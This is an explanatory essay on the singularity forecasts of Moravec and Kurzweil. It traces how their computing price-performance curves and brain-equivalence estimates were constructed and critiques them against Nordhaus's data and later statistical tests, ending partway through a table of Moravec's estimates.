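# Singularity charts of computing power and paradigm shifts, and their return in AGI essays of the 2020s

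## The two charts, who drew them, and how to read their scales

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when intelligence greater than ours drives technical change faster than unaided people can follow. Between the late 1980s and 2005, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several other writers argued that it was only decades away. They based much of their case on two kinds of chart.

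One chart shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought in each year, with years along the bottom and speed on the vertical axis. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 on a scale where each major vertical division is a thousandfold increase. The dots rise from left to right and curve slightly upward. Moravec extended the trend into the 2020s, where it reached the speed he thought would match a human brain.

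The other chart plots events. Kurzweil (2005) called his version "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near*. A dot's horizontal position shows how many years ago an event took place, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. The origin of life is at the top left, because two billion years passed before complex cells appeared. The personal computer is at the bottom right, because it came only fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The Cambrian explosion (when the main animal body plans arose), *Homo sapiens*, agriculture and printing fall in between, close to a descending diagonal line.

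### From Moore's law to *The Singularity Is Near*

Part of the argument predates both charts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at all such tasks could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but his argument doesn't imply a date.

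Dates came from hardware trends, the best known of which is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the law in its mid-1970s form, in which the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles every 24 months. Smaller circuits also run about twice as fast, so he calculates that computing power quadruples in that time.

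Moravec (1976) had already charted the price of a transistor in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. It fell from $100 in the early 1950s to a fraction of a cent, or tenfold every five years once he counted gains in speed and reliability. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theory was missing, but Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow. A million dollars would buy a thousand small computers in 1976, and he thought matching a human would take the equivalent of a million. He expected a boom in cheap processors to cut costs a hundredfold in the next five years, followed by a tenfold fall in the five after that, so human equivalence would cost a million dollars in about 1986.

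That date slipped, and Moravec (2004) described how in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he forecast that a fast enough machine would cost $10,000 by 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* (1999) that a $1,000 personal computer would be enough by about 2030. His estimate of the speed required rose a hundredfold along the way. More importantly, he had given up on a project the size of the Apollo programme to fund the machine and was waiting for computing power to become cheap.

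Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the computing curve with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady progress of hardware, citing Moravec. Kurzweil had already predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989) that machines would surpass human intelligence. He spent the 1990s collecting data on technological trends, and then published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the 2001 essay and the 2005 book. The source list for his computing chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, includes Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*. Moravec's and Kurzweil's computing curves therefore agree partly because they share data, so they are not two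 independent findings.

### What "singularity" meant

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as y = 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero, to use Kurzweil's example. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. In a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, he said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The HDSF, a historical dictionary of science fiction, traces the modern use to a 1983 article by Vinge in the magazine *Omni*.

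Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and remarked that von Neumann seemed still to be thinking of ordinary progress. He defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", meaning a limit on prediction. Kurzweil meant a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. He expected to be able to say a good deal about life afterwards. He also conceded that growth rates would stay finite throughout, and that history would only appear to break, from the viewpoint of unenhanced people.

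These meanings can conflict. In a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that their modest claims are compatible but their strong ones are not. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take it over, which Good's argument gives strong reason to doubt. The curves can therefore at most describe the trend up to the arrival of such AI, and are a poor guide to what follows.

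Not everyone who wrote about the Singularity was a "singularitarian". According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI alignment, Mark Plus coined the word, and Yudkowsky asked for it when he set out to build a movement, which gathered around the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* reserves the name for people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about. Kurzweil used it more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. He included himself, and titled one of his chapters "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

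### One series on three kinds of paper

Over eight years, a quantity that doubles every year might run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256. On ordinary graph paper with an axis 256 millimetres tall, the first four points lie within 16 millimetres of the bottom, and the last step takes up half the height.

If the vertical axis has a log scale instead, equal distances on it stand for equal multiplications. The distance from 2 to 4 is the same as from 128 to 256, since each is a doubling, so the eight points climb in equal steps along a straight line. Moravec and Kurzweil used this type of chart, called a semi-log chart, for computing. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means the doubling time is shrinking. Moravec (1998) read the bend in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, the version of his chart that went into *Robot*, as "an accelerating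 rate of innovation".

If the years are also on a log scale, the result is a log-log chart. Years 1, 2, 4 and 8 are then equally spaced. The values for those years are 2, 4, 16 and 256, which rise by one doubling, then two, then four, so the series that was straight on the semi-log chart now curves upward. A power law is straight on a log-log chart because doubling the time always multiplies the value by the same factor, as with the squares 1, 4, 16 and 64 for the same four years. Readers therefore need to check both axes before they can tell what a straight line means.

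### Three ways to grow

Singularity writers often spoke of exponential growth when they meant something faster. The table compares three invented quantities that all equal 1 at time t = 0. The exponential one doubles every 4 units of time. The double exponential one, 2^(2^(t/8) − 1), has an exponent that itself grows exponentially. The hyperbolic one is 16/(16 − t).

| Time t | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
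|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 14 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | infinite |
| 24 | 64 | 128 | no value |

Only the quantity in the hyperbolic column becomes infinite within a finite time. Its first doubling takes 8 units, the next 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 16 units because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … adds up to 16. The doubling times of the double exponential also shrink (8, 4.7, 3.3, 2.6, …), but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and the quantity is therefore finite at every date.

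All three curves look flat and then steep on a linear chart that covers enough time. On a semi-log chart, the exponential is straight, while the other two bend upward and stay close together for a long time. At time 12 they are at 3.6 and 4, a difference that scatter in real data would easily hide. An upward bend is therefore good evidence that growth is faster than exponential, but weak evidence that it will become infinite at some date.

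Log-log paper distinguishes hyperbolic growth from exponential and double exponential growth if the horizontal axis shows the time remaining until the critical date. As the remaining time halves from 16 units to 8, 4, 2 and 1, the hyperbolic quantity doubles at each step and traces a straight line. The exponential levels off near 16 and the double exponential near 8. The milestone plot has this kind of axis because it counts years back from the present. If each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present, the dots form a straight diagonal and the frequency of events grows hyperbolically. Kurzweil nevertheless described order and complexity as growing exponentially in these charts.

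### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technical progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and after which it soon turns explosive. He marked the knee on a linear plot, but an exponential curve has no such point mathematically. Moving ten doublings along the curve multiplies every value by 1,024, and if the range of the vertical axis grows by the same factor, the plot looks exactly the same. Wherever the plot ends, the curve is at less than 1 percent of its final height seven doublings earlier. The apparent knee therefore moves with the right-hand edge, and a plot that ends at the present makes explosive growth appear to be just beginning. On a semi-log chart, the curve is a straight line with no visible knee.

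Moravec understood this in 1976. The price of a transistor had already fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold, yet he wrote that within a decade the current period might seem "merely the flat portion of an exponential rise".

A threshold outside the curve can still make one moment special. In a parable Kurzweil tells, lily pads double every few days until they smother a lake. The last doublings matter to the lake's owner because the lake has a limited size. To defend a knee in this sense, a forecaster has to say what corresponds to the lake and how large it is, neither of which can be determined from the curve's shape.

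### The law of accelerating returns and the argument from the charts

Kurzweil calls the general claim behind both charts the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 account, each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods produced by the last stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth also rises. He treats biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve that rises and then flattens. A new method then takes over, which he calls a paradigm shift, and overall growth continues.

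Kurzweil added a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the speed that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = kW, so W grows exponentially. He then lets N, total spending on computers, grow exponentially as well, which gives dW/dt = kNW, and W becomes a true double exponential. The formula he printed has the square of time in its exponent and so grows more slowly, but his name for it, "double exponential", fits his equations. The model depends mainly on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed. Kurzweil supports this by saying that better computers help engineers design better computers, which is plausible but falls well short of showing that the relation is proportional.

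Kurzweil's argument from this law begins with the age of the trend. He followed the computing curve through five kinds of hardware, starting with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, and took this as a sign that growth would outlive Moore's law. The milestone plot extends the same acceleration back to the origin of life. The trend is also smooth, so a forecaster may extend it and read off the year when it crosses a human level marked on the computing chart. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

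The log scale makes such dates look reliable. If speed doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing speed that is off by a factor of 100 moves the crossing by less than seven years. But if the doubling doesn't continue, the date could be off by any number of years.

A machine that reaches the brain's capacity on these charts still needs the right software to think. Kurzweil called such hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. Moravec argued that the performance of AI programs had kept pace with the speed of the machines available to researchers, so capable software would follow. Vinge described what failure would look like. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the Singularity might never come. In that case, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex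 work of chip design, and the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

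## How the price-of-computing curve was built

Each dot on the computing chart stands for one machine's speed divided by its price. To place a dot, a chart-maker has to choose the machine, rate its speed in a unit that works for every machine on the chart, and adjust its price for inflation. This is much harder for an adding machine from 1905 and a microprocessor from 1995 than for two desktop computers from the same decade. The upward bend in Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves depends a good deal on how they rated the oldest machines.

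### Choosing the machines

Moravec relied on students in a computer architecture class at New York University, whom he thanks beside the chart, for the machines from 1987 to 1994 in his table of 150. In 2001 Kurzweil plotted only 49 machines, which he described as famous calculators and computers without giving a rule for what counts as famous. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists his sources for the 2005 version, which are mostly online timelines, magazine articles and histories of computing, along with Moravec's data. Machines tend to appear in such timelines and histories because they were the first or fastest of their kind, so the 49 were probably closer to the best of their time than to the average.

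The choice of machines matters most in the 1940s. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the Yale economist William Nordhaus published figures for each machine in a similar set, including two from 1946. The BTL Model 5, which Bell Telephone Laboratories built from electrical relays, made about three additions a second and cost about $4.2 million in 1998 dollars. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, made 5,000 additions a second and cost $5.6 million, so it made about 1,100 times as many additions per dollar as the Model 5. Including only ENIAC makes a chart jump in the 1940s, whereas including both machines produces a wide scatter. Moravec's larger sample has such a scatter, which narrows in the 1990s. He attributed the narrowing to competition that drove weak machines off the market.

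### Rating an adding machine and a microprocessor on one scale

Moravec's unit, millions of instructions per second, came into general use only in the 1980s, according to *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). For older machines he had to work out a rating from their specifications. In *Mind Children* he defined computing power as the amount of information that a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), gives the formula as

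power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is an estimate of how many bits one operation delivers, based on the machine's memory in bits and its word length, the number of binary digits it handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. One MIPS equals 20 million of these units.

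ENIAC is a good example because its specifications are simple. It took 0.0002 seconds to add and 0.003 seconds to multiply, for a weighted average of 0.00055 seconds. Nordhaus credits it with about 800 bits of memory, and the base-2 logarithm of 800 is 9.6. Its ten-digit numbers correspond to about 33 bits, and half of that is 16.6. With these values, the top line of the formula comes to about 32. Dividing by 0.00055 gives nearly 59,000 units, or 0.003 MIPS (3,000 instructions per second), which agrees with the rating in Nordhaus's table. ENIAC cost $5.64 million, so $1,000 bought about half an instruction per second in 1946.

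Addition speed dominates the result. Doubling ENIAC's memory would raise its rating by only 3 percent. This makes the formula usable for early machines, because addition times are often the only reliable figures historians have for them. But a machine that can do very little can also score well. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 census could only count cards. Nordhaus's table still lists a multiplication speed for it, about one multiplication every three minutes, because he treated multiplication on such machines as repeated addition.

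The opposite problem arises with modern computers, which do far more than arithmetic. By convention, a VAX-11/780 minicomputer has a speed of one MIPS, and testers rated later machines by comparing their results on standard programs with the VAX's. In a later version of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) compared rating computers by MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed, fuel economy and safety. He therefore linked several measures in his own series: addition time for the earliest devices, an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation for machines from the Second World War to about 1975, and modern test programs after that.

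A series with this many links could drift, so Nordhaus had his colleague Ray Fair time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. Applied to these times, Moravec's formula made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, while the linked series gave 410 billion. The common scale therefore holds up well for plain arithmetic across more than eleven orders of magnitude, but the number's meaning is much less clear for work that early machines could not do at all.

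### From a price tag to $1,000

Kurzweil stated his prices in constant (inflation-adjusted) dollars, but the choice of adjustment has little effect on the chart. Nordhaus found in 2001 that calculation had become 1.3 trillion times cheaper than hand reckoning relative to consumer prices, and 5.1 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. These figures differ by a factor of about four, which is small on a chart whose vertical axis covers some fifteen orders of magnitude.

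The $1,000 figure is only a ratio, and it treats a machine that cost millions as if it came in small, separately useful pieces. No one could buy $1,000 worth of ENIAC, and most users of large computers in the following decades rented time on them. A purchase price also omits operators, electricity and repairs. These were a substantial share of the cost of many machines before the personal computer, so Nordhaus included them, along with interest and depreciation, in his cost per calculation. Omitting these running costs makes early machines look cheaper than they were, so in this respect a chart of purchase prices understates progress.

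### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil divided the curve into five "paradigms". The electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census came first, followed by relay machines such as the wartime codebreaking machine "Robinson", vacuum-tube computers such as the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS, computers made of separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, the only paradigm Moore's law describes. Kurzweil named three-dimensional circuits as the likely sixth. His claim that growth outlives any single technology depends more on the line continuing through these changes than on its steepness.

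The line continues through the last three of these technologies. Nordhaus found in 2001 that, after the switch to electronic computers, progress was "virtually unbroken" as tubes gave way to transistors and transistors to microprocessors. But he found almost no progress while calculators were mechanical. He retells a story from Tokyo in 1946 that suggests how little these machines had achieved, in which a champion abacus user won four of five contests against the US Army's most expert electric-calculator operator in Japan.

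Dividing speed by purchase price converts Nordhaus's averages into Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second per $1,000. In 1900, $1,000 bought about 0.006 instructions per second, or one every three minutes. In 1940 it bought about 0.005, because machines had become faster but also much more expensive. Kurzweil's fitted curve starts far lower, at 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900, or one every 28 hours. It rises about six-thousandfold to 0.06 by 1940 and reaches 0.34 by 1946, close to ENIAC's 0.5 instructions per second per $1,000.

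At the left-hand edge of the chart, the two sets of figures therefore differ by a factor of about 600. Nordhaus warned that his data for early machines were crude, but the conflicting speed estimates he found differed by at most a factor of three. If his averages are roughly right, the curve is flat for forty years and then rises sharply. There would then be no steady acceleration in the first four decades of Kurzweil's curve, and no evidence from it that calculators and relays belonged to the same trend as electronics. Moravec's account lies between the two. He wrote that calculation speed rose a thousandfold over hand methods from 1900 to 1940, and that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980.

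### Nordhaus's debt to Moravec

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 2001 that his data drew heavily on Moravec's, and he named Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as another source. His 2001 series was therefore not independent confirmation of the two futurists' charts. Neither source explained its figures for machines from before 1945, and when Nordhaus asked Moravec and Kurzweil how they had derived them, he received no useful answer. With the help of Eric Weese of Yale, he found at least partial performance data for ten of the eighteen earliest machines, but nothing reliable for the other eight.

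By 2002 Nordhaus had concluded that some of Moravec's data were inaccurate, and he began checking the full set against original sources. His 2007 article uses mostly different material. It covers 253 devices, with data from US Army surveys of early computers, Knight, and John McCallum's online list. For the years before 1940, Nordhaus and Weese gathered data on 32 technologies, of which Nordhaus considered twelve reasonably reliable. His estimate for hand calculation still relies partly on Moravec.

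AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, reports in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee also took much of their data on computing from Moravec. Three data sets that seem to agree may therefore all come from one list of machines, for which Moravec provided little documentation. The 2007 data are the better test because most of them come from other sources. They confirm the enormous total improvement, but not the smooth bend.

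### Where the second exponential comes from

To describe the bend in the curve, Moravec wrote that computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966 and one year by 2001. Kurzweil also offered a mechanism for the acceleration, whereas Moravec only observed it and remarked that doubling times might shorten further.

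He set it out most clearly in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V, W and N are again speed per fixed sum, knowledge and spending, and the four c's are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Putting the first and third equations into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left:

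(1/W) dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)

The right-hand side is simply N multiplied by c₁c₂. The growth rate of W therefore rises exactly as fast as spending does. The solution is

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

where A is a constant, and since V is proportional to W, price-performance follows the same path. This is a double exponential. But if spending stays level, c₄ is zero, the growth rate is constant and W grows as an ordinary exponential. The feedback between computers and knowledge produces one exponential, and the second comes entirely from the assumption that N grows exponentially. Kurzweil defended that assumption by pointing to the long growth of the economy and the faster growth of the computer industry. That is a reasonable observation about the past, but it is something he put into the model and did not derive from it.

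The t² in the 2001 formula came from an algebra mistake. Kurzweil wrote the speed as Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where Ca to Cd are constants. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, rather than by a fixed percentage as in a double exponential, and its curve on a semi-log chart is a parabola. The 2005 appendix corrects the algebra.

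Kurzweil also considered stronger feedback. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², or to any power of W above one, it becomes infinite at a finite date. He set these equations aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far matched a double exponential. He preferred a growth rate proportional to W + W ln W, which also gives a double exponential, reasoning that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. A small change in the assumed feedback, which no one had measured, thus determines whether the curve stays finite.

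### The fitted formula

For his forecasts Kurzweil didn't estimate the constants in the model. He fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines directly:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Before 11 is subtracted, the exponent is 6.00 in 1900 and 20.40 in 2000, so it grows by a factor of 3.4 per century. Subtracting 11 gives 10^−5 calculations per second in 1900 and 10^9.4, about 2.5 billion, in 2000. For 2023, the exponent before subtraction is 27.0, and the formula gives 10^16, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a human brain.

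The slope of the exponent gives the doubling time, which is about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. The growth rate takes 57 years to double, so the curve bends gently, and the bend hardly affects the nearer forecast. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years after 2000, speed per dollar would reach 10^16 in 2026 instead of 2023. The bend matters much more for the forecast about the whole human race. Kurzweil's formula reaches 10^26 in 2049, while growth at the constant rate of 2000 would reach it in about 2066.

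The formula also provides a test of the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending. In the formula, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so spending on computing should have risen by the same factor, or about 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put the resources for computation at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. The model would then require spending of nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the industry sold adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Nordhaus estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when that industry emerged in the 1870s.

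Actual spending must have grown far faster than 1.2 percent a year, so the model predicts a much sharper bend than the one Kurzweil fitted. The model could match his curve if each improvement took more effort than the last, so that rising budgets sped up progress only slightly. The equations have no term for this, so they show that a double exponential is possible without explaining the one Kurzweil fitted.

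The regression in Nordhaus's 2007 article estimates growth separately for each decade. The table shows his rates of price decline as doubling times for speed per dollar, next to the doubling times that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus: doubling time in years | Kurzweil's formula: doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | almost no growth | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
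| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The two columns show fairly similar total growth from 1945 to 2005, about twelve orders of magnitude for Nordhaus and eleven for the formula, but the growth follows different paths. Nordhaus's data have a sharp break, most likely in 1944, then a gradual slowdown into the 1980s, which he could not explain, and then a second burst. Growth after 1985 was faster than in any earlier period, so the postwar data do contain an acceleration, but it came in one step, while the formula describes a steady acceleration.

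Even the speed of the last burst depends on how performance is defined. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell at a continuous rate of about 57 percent a year between 1990 and 2002, so the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 1.2 years. Paul Chwelos estimated prices for the qualities that buyers of desktop computers valued, and found a decline of 37 percent a year from 1990 to 1998, or a doubling every 1.9 years. The one-year doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil reported for the late 1990s applies to raw speed, which was improving faster than computers as a whole.

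### The change of unit in 2000

Any check of the forecasts should account for the type of calculation they assume. In 2001 Kurzweil noted that his data for 2000 and beyond assume "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations that an artificial neural network performs at each connection. He expected this type to dominate eventually, especially in machines that imitate the brain. He judged these calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of a conventional processor such as the Pentium III, particularly in analogue electronics.

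The unit therefore changes partway along the curve, but the formula has no jump at 2000. Its value for 2000, 2.5 billion calculations per second, is close to what conventional computers delivered. Nordhaus's averages for 2001 come to about 1.8 billion instructions per second for $1,000. If the values after 2000 count the cheaper operations, a conventional machine could be a hundred times slower than the curve indicates and still fit the forecast. The curve's value of 10^16 for 2023 would then correspond to only about 10^14 ordinary calculations per second.

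Kurzweil estimated that a factor of 100 equaled about six years of progress, and fewer years later in the century. His formula is consistent with this, since it passes 10^18 in about 2029. Six years is a small error for a forecast made more than two decades ahead, but when someone compares the curve with the chips of a given year, a factor of 100 can decide whether the forecast succeeded. The 2005 appendix prints the same formula and the same date of 2023 but omits the note.

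### Is growth faster than exponential?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the bend statistically. They used Koh and Magee's data on storing, transmitting and processing information. Each of these functions had one series for performance (for storage, the amount stored per unit of volume) and one for performance per unit of cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only machines that set a record when they appeared. This rule is clearer than selecting by fame and avoids the need to find every mediocre machine, but it describes the best technology of each date, not the typical one.

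They fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape, λ (lambda):

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero. The researchers also accounted for the similarity between successive records. A simple straight-line fit ignores this similarity, which can make a trend look more certain than it is.

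λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. The fits also implied dates at which performance would become infinite, but the errors were so large that the dates had no practical meaning. The researchers added that infinite performance is physically impossible. Even if the hyperbola correctly described the past, the trend would therefore have to break before the implied date.

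They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a broken exponential, which is two ordinary exponentials joined at a year determined by the data. They used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but all these differences were too small to decide between the curves. The curves nearly coincide over the period of the data, while their projections for later decades diverge greatly.

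The test therefore does not establish the steady acceleration that the word "superexponential" suggests. A single exponential would also fail to fit forty flat years followed by sixty steep ones, even if growth was steady on either side of the break. The rejection is as compatible with Nordhaus's jump in the 1940s as with Kurzweil's steady acceleration. Nagy and colleagues were reluctant to interpret the breaks they found as technological revolutions, and they warned that a forecaster who allows one change of trend has no reason to rule out another. The same warning applies to anyone who extends the latest segment.

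Some later researchers still described the long-run trend as a plain exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats each technology as improving at a constant yearly rate, and cites work by Nordhaus from 2007 among its evidence. A constant rate may be a good approximation over a few decades, but for computing over the whole century it conflicts with both Nordhaus's break and the 2011 tests. Those tests can't settle whether the price of computing had a break or a smooth bend, partly because the curves fit almost equally well, and partly because Koh and Magee's computing data come largely from Moravec's list of machines.

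## How a brain was turned into a line on the chart

The price curve gives a date for human-level hardware only if the brain has a value on the same axis. A brain has no clock speed and executes no instructions, so this value has to be an estimate of how fast a computer would need to be to do a brain's work. Moravec took a piece of nervous tissue whose job robot programs could already do, worked out the speed those programs needed, and scaled it up to the whole brain. Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections in the brain by how often each can act, though he later used scaling as well. Their published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^19 operations per second.

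### Scaling up a retina

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs performed similar operations. In his 1998 paper, Moravec started from the million nerve fibres that carry the retina's output to the brain. Each one signals differences in light across a small patch of the image, or changes there over time, so together they make a million detections of edges and motion. The retina does this about ten times a second, and a vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection:

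1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at 100,000 times the size of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec built robot vision systems himself, so his estimate for the retina has some basis in engineering. His extrapolation to the whole brain is much weaker. He described the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a square centimetre in area. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times larger, so his ratio of 100,000 assumes a retina about a third of that size. The extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that most of the brain remains mysterious, but thought its neurons seemed to do about as much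 work as those of the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec offered two checks on the result. One was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check could not rule out a brain figure a hundred times higher, which would have implied an efficiency of one three-thousandth.

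The other check used memory. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at that ratio. This check is weak evidence about brains because the one byte was a guess and Moravec himself attributed the ratio to what computer buyers want.

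### Counting connections

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps

He assumed that most of the brain's computing takes place in its connections, and called the total conservatively high.

The 200 is the most doubtful of the three numbers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil based a similar total on a reset time of five milliseconds, which would allow a connection to act 200 times a second. That is a maximum, and most neurons fire far less often. In a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith estimates that a synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. At one calculation per signal, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would do at most 10^14 calculations per second, which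 is Moravec's figure.

By 2005 Kurzweil had rounded his estimate down to 10^16. Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that four approaches based on working models of brain regions had given between 10^14 and 10^16, and that he had taken the top of the range to be cautious. Carlsmith describes two of these approaches, both similar to Moravec's method. One scaled up Lloyd Watts's model of how the auditory system locates sounds, and gave 10^14. The other used a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, which scales to 10^15 for the whole brain.

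Kurzweil also gave a figure for imitating the brain in much more detail. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he allowed 100 signals a second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal, to capture the complicated responses of individual neurons and connections. This gives 10^19 cps, a thousand times the figure he used for his 2023 date.

Kurzweil's later figures are lower. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second. He said in an interview about the book on the radio programme Science Friday that he had figured on "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12, for what human beings can do.

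### Moravec's three figures

Moravec arrived at 10^14 on his third attempt. In 1976, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state once per millisecond. That allows 40 × 10^12 bits of change per second. By the same measure, he rated the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, at no more than 10^7 bits per second. He called the difference a factor of about a million. Because a PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions per second, this put the brain at about 10^12 instructions per second.

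The table follows the account that Moravec gave in 2004.

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | switching neurons | 10^12 | a large dedicated project, in about ten years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
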